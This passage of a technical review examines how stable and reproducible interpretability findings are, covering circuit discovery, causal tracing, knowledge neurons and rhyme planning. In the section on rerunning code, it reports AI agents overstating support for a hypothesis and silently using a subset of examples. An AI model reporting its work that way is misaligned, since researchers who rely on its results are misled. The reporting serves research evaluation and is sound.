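Huang used the sums to test whether the five heads matter for copying in particular. The drop on copying exceeded the drop on sums by 0.139 nats (p = 0.078), so the drop on sums was about 0.27 nats, two thirds as large. Huang ran the larger experiment, with 500 examples per task, only once and had committed in advance to reporting the result. The effect on copying again exceeded both controls, but the evidence that the heads matter specifically for copying was weaker (p = 0.274).

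A p-value of this kind measures how the selected heads rank among random groups of heads. More prompts make the estimate of that rank more precise, but they don't necessarily lower the p-value. In the larger run, which gives the better estimate, more than a quarter of random groups are at least as specific to copying as the selected heads.

Removing these heads may harm almost any task because three are in the first layer and one is in the second, and every later layer depends on what these early layers write to the residual stream. Huang compared the margin only with groups from the whole network, but groups matched by layer would have been a fairer test. Sums are also a weak comparison task because the model can't do them, so a lower log-probability on sums doesn't show that it lost any ability to add.

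The correlation of 0.974 shows that ranking the heads on new sequences of the same kind would give nearly the same order. It doesn't show why the top heads matter. Huang's evidence supports the claim that removing these heads harms copying more than removing comparable heads does, but not the claim that they specialize in copying.

Alam found a wider gap between how repeatable scores were and whether they measured what they were meant to. In Qwen2.5-7B, scores meant to identify heads responsible for bias had a reliability of about 0.95. They also had a correlation of −0.95 with scores computed by comparing long answers with short ones, regardless of bias, which suggested that the heads tracked length. To test this, Alam asked the same questions with instructions to answer briefly or in detail. Among the brief answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the scores, so length was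 not the explanation. But in 59 of the 60 brief answers, the "unfair" label coincided with whether the answer named a social group, so the data couldn't show which of the two the heads responded to. Removing the supposed bias heads did not reduce the rate of unfair answers for any set Alam tried. Removing heads selected with the labels reversed did disrupt the model's refusals, so the experiment could detect an effect.

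## Why circuits change with the sample and the analysis

Huang's ranking of 144 heads was almost the same in both halves of the data, but a repeatable ranking doesn't guarantee a repeatable circuit. To find a circuit, a researcher scores thousands of edges and applies a cutoff. There are nearly always some edges close to the cutoff, so small changes in their scores can change which edges are in the circuit.

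### A cutoff magnifies small changes

The table gives invented average scores for six edges in two samples of prompts. The researcher keeps every edge that scores at least 0.50.

| Edge | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Kept in sample 1 | Kept in sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.53 | 0.48 | yes | no |
| C | 0.52 | 0.49 | yes | no |
| D | 0.49 | 0.52 | no | yes |
| E | 0.47 | 0.51 | no | yes |
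| F | 0.10 | 0.12 | no | no |

No score changes by more than 0.05, and the two columns of scores have a correlation of 0.99. But the first circuit is {A, B, C} and the second is {A, D, E}, so their Jaccard index is only 1/5. Keeping the top three edges instead of using a cutoff would give the same two circuits.

If an edge has a true score of $\mu$, the cutoff is $t$ and the errors are roughly normal, the edge passes with probability

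$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - t}{\mathrm{SE}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two independent samples disagree about the edge with probability $2p(1-p)$. With a standard error of 0.05, they disagree 45% of the time about an edge with a true score of 0.52, but only 4% of the time about one with a true score of 0.60.

The search procedure can magnify these differences. ACDC, a widely used program for finding circuits, removes edges one at a time, so each removal changes the network in which it tests the next edge. Other programs score all edges at once, remove those below a cutoff, and then discard any edge that no longer connects to the rest of the circuit, so losing one edge that scored just below the cutoff can eliminate a whole path.

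### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues first measured how much edge scores vary across prompts. They patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time, on the indirect-object task and a task of completing a range of years. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), the fast gradient approximation described in the first section, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. This raises $c$ in the formula for relative error from about 0.5 to more than 1, so EAP needs at least four times as many prompts for the same precision.

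They then tested how much whole circuits vary in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The third task was subject-verb agreement, which requires choosing the verb form that matches a singular or plural noun. They used EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP that averages the slope at several points between the two inputs. They ran it on 100 bootstrap samples, on newly generated datasets, and on paraphrased prompts.

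| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard, all tasks tested | Mean Jaccard without subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

The first column isn't a fair comparison because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. The second column averages their published results for the other two tasks, and there the bootstrap looks even less stable. Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.43 share about 60% of their edges.

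Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for a stable circuit. Only one bootstrap result was above that, a perfect 1.00 for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, but that circuit appears to consist of a single edge.

Bootstrap samples also repeat inputs, so a typical one contains about 63% of the distinct prompts. But the average score varies about as much between bootstrap samples as between fresh samples of the same size, so the gap between bootstrap samples and new datasets probably comes from some other difference in the data. In Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits for indirect objects gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Much of the low overlap is therefore between circuits that don't reproduce the behavior.

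### Changing the analysis

The researcher also chooses how to approximate the effects, how to combine scores across prompts, and what to put in place of a removed activation. Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of these choices on a fixed dataset in the instruction-tuned Llama. For completing years, one combination produced a circuit with 28 edges and another produced one with 10, and the two circuits shared only three edges. Both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so a researcher could not use error rates to choose between them.

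Méloux and colleagues varied several choices at once in GPT-2 small and obtained 330 circuits for the same task. Together, these circuits used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. Seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, while about half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10%. The choices therefore mostly affected which edges from a fairly small pool were included in the circuit.

The way researchers measure a circuit's quality can also be unstable. A common measure, faithfulness, is the ratio

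$$\frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}},$$

where $Q$ is how much the behavior score changes between the corrupted prompt and the original one. A perfect circuit scores 1. But if the full model barely reacts to a particular change of prompt, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can be huge. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, describe a prompt on which the ratio was off by 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges and by about 80 for a larger one. They found that the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on prompts with small denominators, so an extreme ratio usually doesn't mean that the circuit is missing something important. An average of such ratios can still depend heavily on a few prompts.

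In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested 15,840 combinations of choices, or specifications, on GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, with an analysis plan fixed before the main run. The specifications combined six discovery objectives (the quantity the search uses to score edges), seven ablation methods, up to four ways of corrupting prompts, four evaluation metrics, three cutoffs, two prompt variants and five random samples of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale excluded a seventh objective because it crashed on every run.

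Mahale wanted to know whether companies could use circuits in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires, and so used a fixed program to convert each circuit into a short statement. The statement named the dominant part of the network (early, middle or late layers) and described the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a statement. Of these statements, 47.9% placed the behavior in early layers, 43.6% in late layers and 8.5% in middle layers.

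The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen specifications give different statements. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications give statement $c$, it is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

The flip rate was 73.2% for the full statement, 57.3% for the layers alone, and 27.1% for the layers alone among circuits with the same number of edges.

The drop from 57.3% to 27.1% shows that much of the disagreement over layers was between large and small circuits. The statement was the same for all 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more edges, and the published counts imply that it named early layers. For the other 4,869, it named late layers in about 68% of cases, early layers in 19% and middle layers in 13%. But the 27.1% is an average that includes the largest circuits, which lowers it. At each size up to 2,000 edges, the flip rate for the full statement was between 34% and 58%.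 These higher figures are more relevant to researchers, who usually want small circuits.

Standardizing any single choice helped only a little. Using the same evaluation metric throughout lowered the flip rate for the full statement from 73.2% to 59.4%, and no other choice lowered it by more than about 3 percentage points. Using the same random sample of prompts lowered it by only 0.1 points. This is consistent with the bootstrap results. If two specifications lead to different statements because of their ablation methods, the statements will still differ when the prompts are the same. Mahale's statements also describe whole regions of the network, so a circuit can lose many edges without changing its statement.

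Mahale also compared these circuits with random ones, which appeared more stable when all sizes were pooled, with a flip rate of 67.7%. This was an artifact of size, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every head and MLP in the model, so it always produces the same statement. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate for layers was 27.1% for the discovered circuits and 38.2% for the random ones. The discovered circuits therefore contain information about location, but less than a claim about layers suggests.

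Circuit size also affects how much two circuits overlap. The median pair shared only 4% of its edges. But in about 18% of pairs, one circuit had 10 edges and the other had 10,000, so their Jaccard index couldn't exceed 0.001.

The study discarded 52% of the specifications because no circuit met the required score. It kept nearly all the specifications that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the circuit damages the behavior, but only 22% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how much of the behavior the circuit can produce alone. The study's percentages therefore describe an unbalanced set of analyses. They also come from one small model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat the study on a second model but had not yet done so.

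### Whether different circuits do the same thing

Two circuits can have different edges and still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this is common. They gave models a list of random words, repeated the first five, and asked for the word that had followed them. They drew each list from one of four word-frequency bands or, in a fifth condition, from all four. With ACDC, they extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

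The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for two circuits from the same word-frequency band and 0.366 for two from different bands. Changing the frequency of the words therefore added little to the variation between repeated extractions.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested each circuit on words from the other bands, where its average accuracy was within about 0.03 of its accuracy on its own band in every model. They also added edges found in only one condition to the edges shared by all five. The added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on their own condition, so they weren't specialized for it. These tests kept only the selected edges. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of a selected component. Doing that here raised the accuracy of the shared edges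 by 0.22 to 0.85 and would have hidden much of the difference between circuits.

A positive control showed that the method can detect when computations differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorized answer after another. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. Circuits for different rules had a Jaccard index of 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

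The evidence for interchangeable circuits isn't perfect. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer words, while circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. Edges specific to a condition also helped that condition slightly more than others, by 0.016 to 0.029. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced removed activations with zeros instead of activations from a corrupted prompt. But with zeros, circuits in the three largest models hardly worked, so this comparison provides little evidence about those models.

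Mahale reached nearly the opposite conclusion by comparing which individual examples two circuits got right. The comparison used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2),$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two circuits' accuracies. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples with a kappa of 0.015, which implies that chance alone would give about 59.7%. Mahale concludes that they are functionally uncorrelated and therefore not interchangeable.

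| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia, five sizes | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | Copying from a repeated list | Indirect objects |
| What varied | Word frequency and the sampled words | Mostly the method of analysis |
| Circuits | 75 | 3,218 distinct circuits from 7,561 specifications |
| Accuracy of the circuits | At least 80% of the full model's, except in the smallest model | From about 51% to 95%, depending on size |
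| Main test | Whether a circuit works on other conditions' inputs | Whether two circuits get the same examples right |

Both results can be right, because they describe different sets of circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one method and compared circuits that nearly all perform the task well, whereas many of Mahale's circuits don't. A third of Mahale's specifications use the smallest circuits, which have 10 edges and were right on only about half of the examples. That is no better than guessing if the score only measures which of two names is more probable. Finding two different circuits that can't do the task doesn't show that the model has two ways of doing it.

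For accurate circuits, kappa is a poor test of whether two circuits do the same thing. Two circuits that are each right on 95% of examples must agree on at least 90%, but kappa will be near zero if they fail on different examples. The agreement that Bayat Makou and colleagues report is also a poor test, because it is close to what independent errors would produce. In all but the smallest model, pairs of their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. The circuits were about 88% to 96% accurate, so independent errors would produce agreement of about 79% to 92%. Their case therefore depends on the transfer tests and the positive control, and a low kappa for their circuits would not refute it.

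Different methods of analysis can still produce circuits that differ in function. Bayat Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits of the same size as ACDC's. In the four larger models, the EAP-IG circuits had accuracies of 2% to 15%, compared with 88% to 96% for ACDC's. A more informative version of Mahale's grid would include only circuits that perform the task well alone, and would test whether each works on the others' inputs.

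### Redundancy and non-identifiability

Suppose that heads A and B both write the right answer to the residual stream, and the model needs only one of them:

$$M = \max(a, b).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are 1 when the heads work and 0 when the researcher removes them. A method that scores heads separately will miss the redundant pair. A method that removes heads one after another will discard whichever it tests first and keep the other, which has become essential, so it returns {B} if it starts with A and {A} if it starts with B.

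Both circuits reproduce the behavior perfectly on every possible prompt. Testing more prompts gives a more precise estimate of each circuit's error, but it can't show which circuit is better because the true difference is zero, a problem called non-identifiability. Removing both heads together, however, shows that the behavior depends on the pair.

More data can make the answer repeatable without making it unique. A program that always tests head A first will return {B} from every sample, with a Jaccard index of 1, although {A} is just as good. High stability therefore doesn't prove that a circuit is the only explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that some of the instability they measured may come from small samples or approximation errors, which better methods could reduce, so low stability doesn't prove non-identifiability either.

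The clearest evidence for non-identifiability comes from small networks. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe an earlier exhaustive search of networks trained on simple logical functions, which found several circuits with zero error and several valid interpretations of each circuit. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size. For large language models, the evidence is indirect. The transfer tests show that many different sets of edges are sufficient, but Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the model has several independent pathways.

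More data also won't help if different prompts really use different edges. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. Suppose edge X has an effect of 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, and edge Y has the reverse. Both average 0.5, so a cutoff of 0.4 keeps both, although no prompt uses both edges. A larger sample would only make this misleading circuit more stable.

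This may also explain how paraphrased datasets could produce similar circuits in the study by Méloux and colleagues. If each dataset mixes many wordings, the averages will be similar even if each wording uses its own edges.

Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers a task in every wording. But circuits with different edges may still perform the same computation, so supporting this conclusion requires transfer tests between templates. In one relevant case they report, patching a circuit found on another prompt pushed the model toward singular verbs instead of the intended plural ones.

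### Making circuits more stable

The simplest remedy is to find the circuit several times and keep the edges that recur, but the result depends heavily on how often an edge must recur. In the largest Pythia model, the edges that appeared in all five conditions had only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest. They were also more stable, with an average Jaccard index of 0.656 between sets in the largest model, compared with 0.366 for full circuits from different bands. Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions probably fails because different runs select different edges from an interchangeable group, as the lasso does with similar neurons.

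Another approach is to improve the scores. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average slope along the way. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies each step's slope by the change in that step. If $a^0, \dots, a^K$ are an activation's values at $K+1$ points between the two inputs, and $g^k$ is the slope of the behavior score at point $k$, the two scores are

$$\text{EAP-IG: } (a^K - a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k).$$

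Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in the first step, where the slope is 1, and by 0.1 in the second, where the slope is 5. EAP-IG gives it a score of 3, and CEAP gives it 1.4. EAP-IG's score is too high because it weights both steps equally, although the activation barely moves in the second, steeper step. Wu and colleagues prove that when a score is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by the size of their effects, while EAP-IG may not.

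Wu and colleagues tested CEAP on three tasks and four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using four samples of 1,000 prompts each. CEAP's circuits generally overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful. But this improvement applies only to resampling prompts from a single template. They also tested models trained to have few nonzero weights, hoping that these would use one circuit for all templates. Overlap between templates increased, but so did overlap between unrelated tasks, so the models may have been reusing the same components for different purposes.

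*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method with a mathematical guarantee. The method deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p$, runs any circuit-finding program on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component only if, with high confidence, the program would select it in more than a fraction $\tau$ of such runs.

The guarantee covers small edits to the dataset, where an edit means adding, deleting or replacing one example. An edit can affect a run only if the edited example survives the random deletion. All $r$ edited examples are deleted with probability $p^r$, so $r$ edits can lower a component's share by at most $1 - p^r$. A share above $\tau$ therefore stays above one half as long as

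$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac12, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, this allows one edit. Even with this guarantee, a component's share could fall to about 0.55 after that edit, so rerunning the whole method with the same threshold might leave it out.

In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits were much smaller than ordinary EAP-IG circuits with the same perfect accuracy on held-out prompts. They contained 12.9% of the model's edges rather than 30% for indirect objects, and 1% rather than 4% for completing years. Anani and colleagues chose the settings and circuit sizes that scored best on the test prompts, so these differences in size may be somewhat exaggerated.

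The largest gains were in image recognition. On a set of difficult photographs, certified circuits had an accuracy of 94%, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full network. But each circuit was tested only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100%, so these figures don't show that the circuits recognize images better than the full network.

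The guarantee doesn't cover a different ablation method, metric or circuit-finding program, the kinds of choices that mattered most in Mahale's grid. It also doesn't cover a completely new dataset, because replacing all 100 training prompts would take 100 edits and the guarantee covered at most 59 in the language experiments. To reach 59, Anani and colleagues deleted each prompt with 99% probability, so each run used about one prompt on average.

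## What happened when localization claims were tested again

Rerunning a localization study's original code on the original data checks whether the same numbers come out. Repeating the study with new prompts, another dataset or another model checks whether the finding extends beyond the first sample. Researchers can also test a prediction that the localization claim implies but the original study never measured. For example, if one layer stores a fact, changing that layer should be a good way to change the fact. A claim can pass one of these tests and fail another, as happened with Huang's claims about copying heads.

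### Running the same code again

The same code can give different results on another computer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways do nothing on the study's prompts unless an intervention switches them on, and they can then produce the expected answer. Liu and Chen measured how well various scores identify the interventions that succeed through these pathways. When they reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different GPU, several AUROCs changed by up to 0.21.

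Some of Liu and Chen's interventions use a direction found by an optimizer, and small numerical differences between GPUs can lead it to a different one. The number of successes that depended on a planted pathway also changed. Small counts may have magnified the effect, since Liu and Chen scored configurations with as few as five of these successes. With five among 500, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.12. Liu and Chen therefore report only averages over many configurations. Some scores calculated over all interventions, successful or not, agreed closely between the two GPUs.

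*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), a study of how models write rhymes, reports that changing the software that runs the model moved a headline probability from 0.777 to 0.687, with identical weights. Jacopin also found that earlier code had read activations from the wrong point in the network. That code showed three rhyme features as active, with values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36, but at the correct point all three were exactly zero. Rerunning the earlier code would not have exposed the error, because it would have produced the same wrong values.

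In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) used an automated evaluator to rerun the experiments from 30 interpretability projects and fill in a checklist for each. Ten of the projects were repositories by human researchers. AI agents had produced the other 20, half of which were replications of published work. Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that didn't match the results.

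A project failed if it missed a single item, and the items included duplicated code and missing software packages, so these figures don't mean that 90% of the findings were wrong. The evaluator also ran three times, and one negative verdict was enough for a failure. Three of the study's authors served as the human experts and identified 87 failures. The evaluator found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed.

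Some of the failures were serious. One agent tried to replicate the circuit for identifying indirect objects and concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another project, removing the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. Among the human-written repositories, one lacked the code for both its probes and its tests of robustness to attacks, and another contained a notebook that wouldn't open.

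A third agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's outputs and the model's, while the evaluator got 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without disclosing it. If it calculated the correlation over 20 independent examples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.85, so the two values don't conflict. The problems were that the agent didn't disclose the subset or report an interval. Missing measures of uncertainty were the most common consistency failure Bai and colleagues found.

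### Causal tracing and the editing test

The best-known retest of a localization claim concerns factual recall. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researcher runs a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", then runs it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes very unlikely. In a third run, the researcher keeps the noise but restores the original activations at one token and one or more layers. The effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

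$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

If the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 originally, 0.001 with noise and 0.5 after restoration, the effect is 0.54. Meng and colleagues found a strong effect in middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject. They used this result to choose where to apply ROME, an editing method that changes one MLP weight matrix to make the model give a new answer, such as a different city for the Space Needle.

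Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits to a fact work better at layers where tracing finds a larger effect for that fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already completed correctly. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

| Predictor of edit success | Variance explained |
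|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These numbers partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. The 94.7% probably mostly reflects the difference between the last layer and all the others. But the ceiling effect can't account for the whole result. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, other measures of success and tasks such as erasing a fact. Across the tasks and editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most in a task designed to resemble it, where the edit had to restore the right answer to a noisy prompt.

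In the view of Hase and colleagues, causal tracing can correctly show which activations carry information about a fact without showing where to intervene to change the model's answer. An edit at one layer may override what several other layers contribute. Because edits succeed at nearly every layer, a successful edit is also poor evidence for where a model stores a fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites later work on more models that reached the same conclusion, and proposes using gradients to choose the layer instead.

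The tracing result has replicated well as a claim about a region. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the original analysis on Gemma-2-2B and uses it to select layers 3 to 10 for editing. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, extended it to models that generate text by filling in masked words. Two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and two ordinary language models of matching size all had an early-to-middle MLP site at the last token of the subject. In LLaDA and Dream, layer scores from a gradient method and from removing MLP outputs had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with those from tracing. This is a strong replication because the models, the training objective and the method of localization all changed.

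The effect was weaker in the masked models, however. For facts to which the models assigned a probability of at least 0.9, restoring the best location recovered 86% of the lost probability in Llama-3-8B but only 49% in LLaDA. Park and Jo conclude that the masked models spread recall over more layers and positions.

Claims about exact layers have held up less well. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with one wording, layer 12 with a second and layer 20 with a third. These are only a few examples, but they give a researcher no good reason to choose one of those layers to edit. In *Moir* (2026), the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. That analysis used 100 prompts per model, and sampling error alone could shift a broad peak by several layers. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language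 Models* (2026) found the largest effects at the last subject token in four models, but the layers depended on the form of the knowledge. In GPT-J, the effects peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions of rules, and in layers 13 to 15 for specific instances.

Newer evidence on editing is mixed. Park and Jo compared tracing scores with editing success across groups of layers and found a rank correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where editing worked over a much wider range of layers. The 0.98 is consistent with the results of Hase and colleagues, because Park and Jo compared curves averaged over many facts, while Hase and colleagues compared tracing with editing on individual facts. Two smooth curves that both decline toward the last layers will have a high correlation even if tracing can't predict the best layer for any particular fact.

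*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers in a multimodal version of Gemma 3. The traced layers raised one measure of generalization from 70.9 to 75.0 but worsened one measure of side effects from 19.8 to 17.4 (higher is better). The other three measures improved by less than half a point. The last three layers are also a weak baseline, since ROME worked poorly in GPT-J only at the last layer.

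### Knowledge neurons

Earlier work had described MLPs as memories in which some neurons respond to input patterns and their output weights then favor certain next words. In 2022, Damai Dai, Li Dong and colleagues proposed, more specifically, that individual "knowledge neurons" in BERT express particular facts. They scored neurons with a gradient method and kept those that scored highly across several wordings of a fact, usually about four neurons per fact. Suppressing these neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and amplifying them raised it by 31%.

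In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu and colleagues (2024) used the method for locating factual knowledge to find neurons for grammatical patterns, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the following noun. Editing these neurons could change the model's grammar, but the edits often shifted probabilities without changing the model's preferred answer. The method shouldn't work equally well on grammar if it finds where a model keeps its factual knowledge. The researchers also tested facts edited with ROME and found that the changes often failed to carry over to reversed statements or synonyms. A model that had learned a new capital for Canada should also name Canada when asked which country has that capital.

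These results weaken the interpretation that the neurons store facts, but they don't show that the neurons have no effect. The later work on H-Neurons has a similar record, with predictions that held up better than interventions.

### A curve without its mechanism

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the next line. Suppressing these features and injecting one for a different word changed the ending only when the researchers intervened at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a word's feature made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

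Jacopin tested how far this result extends, using four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and published dictionaries of features similar to those from a sparse autoencoder. In all seven combinations of model, dictionary and rhyme tested, the intervention worked at only one position, which gave the curve the same shape as Anthropic's. But the prompts stopped just before the rhyme word, and the effective position was the last token of the prompt in six combinations and the token before it in the seventh. Intervening at any line break had no effect on the rhyme. The injected word became likely enough to change the text in only two combinations, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85.

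Controls showed that the shape of the curve is weak evidence of planning. Jacopin injected random features in three of the combinations, and in 25 of 30 draws the feature's own word also became most likely at the last position. Any direction that promotes a word probably has its strongest effect just before the model chooses the next word. The random features had much smaller effects, so the rhyme features did matter, but the peak's location was not specific to them.

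A prompt that ends just before the rhyme also leaves the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin had the models write a whole line and intervened at the line break before it. In one version of the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines, compared with none without the intervention. The measured effect on the rhyme depended on how Jacopin counted.

| Lines counted as having the new rhyme | No intervention | Intervention |
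|---|---|---|
| All lines ending in the new rhyme | 21 | 38 |
| Only if the last word isn't "around" | 17 | 23 |
| Only if "around" doesn't come before the last word | 20 | 4 |
| Only if "around" doesn't appear at all | 17 | 0 |

The count planned in advance made the intervention look mildly successful because it included lines that began with "around" and then repeated or rhymed with it. Jacopin chose the stricter counts after seeing the data, so they are exploratory, but none of the counts is close to the 70% in Anthropic's test.

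Jacopin's final test copied activations at the line break from one poem to another at every layer, without relying on features. The poems in each pair were identical through the third line except for that line's last word. The new line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the patch (p = 0.12). Jacopin calculates that the test could have detected a rate of 1.4%. But the lines came from seven pairings of poems in a single model, so the result is much stronger evidence about these poems than about rhyming in general.

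Jacopin describes the original mechanism as "not recovered" rather than refuted. Jacopin tested models far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched for features that directly promote rhyme words, whereas Anthropic traced features backward from a finished line. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen did reproduce rhyme planning in Qwen3 models in 2026, and they argue that it emerges with scale. Jacopin also repeated another 2026 study's method for disrupting rhymes. The rhyme rate fell from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B, as in the original study, but the same kind of intervention raised it by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B.

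### Repeating a study on a second dataset

Jiang and Zhang (2026) tested their findings on new data before publishing them in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*. They studied Mamba-2, a type of language model that carries a compressed state from token to token instead of looking back at all earlier tokens. A gate in each head controls how strongly a token changes that state, and many gates respond strongly to boundaries such as the start of a text or a line break. They selected the heads whose gates responded specifically to the start of a text, removed those heads' output, and measured how much worse the model predicted the first eight tokens.

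Jiang and Zhang selected the heads on Wikipedia articles, then repeated the main experiments on a mixed collection of web text, code and books and found the main effect again. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, removing the selected heads raised the prediction error more than removing the same number of random heads did, by 1.12 nats on Wikipedia and 1.11 on the mixed text. In a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the differences were 1.84 and 2.26 nats. Because they reused the heads selected on Wikipedia, the results show that the effect carries over to the mixed text, but not that they would have selected the same heads using that text.

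Three other findings from Wikipedia did not hold on the mixed text. On Wikipedia, removing these heads from the larger model harmed predictions of line breaks 4.2 times as much as predictions at the start of a text. On the mixed text, it harmed them only 0.7 times as much. Another effect appeared to reverse as models grew, from +0.58 to −0.58 nats across four models, but on the mixed text it was never larger than 0.04 nats. Jiang and Zhang suggest that Wikipedia's regular paragraph breaks caused these patterns, and they report all three as specific to that dataset. If they had tested only on Wikipedia, they could have published a false claim about what the heads do.

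They also tested two implications of the claim that these heads are the circuit for text boundaries. One is that if the heads matter because their gates respond to boundaries, disturbing the gates should do about as much damage as removing the heads. Disturbing the gates changed the error by at most 0.16 nats, while removing the heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The heads do matter, but the gates' response to boundaries, which was used to find them, explains little of their effect.

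If the selected heads are the only circuit, removing other heads shouldn't have as large an effect. Jiang and Zhang chose a second set by a different activation rule. In the larger model, it shared only 13 of its 254 heads with the first set, yet removing it did at least as much damage. The overlap weakens the evidence for two separate circuits at the start of a text, where removing the 13 shared heads alone had a large effect (1.26 nats) and removing the other 241 heads in the second set did no more damage than removing random heads. For line breaks, both sets still had clear effects without the shared heads (6.58 and 1.68 nats), which is much better evidence that the first set isn't unique.

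### What brain imaging adds to the comparison

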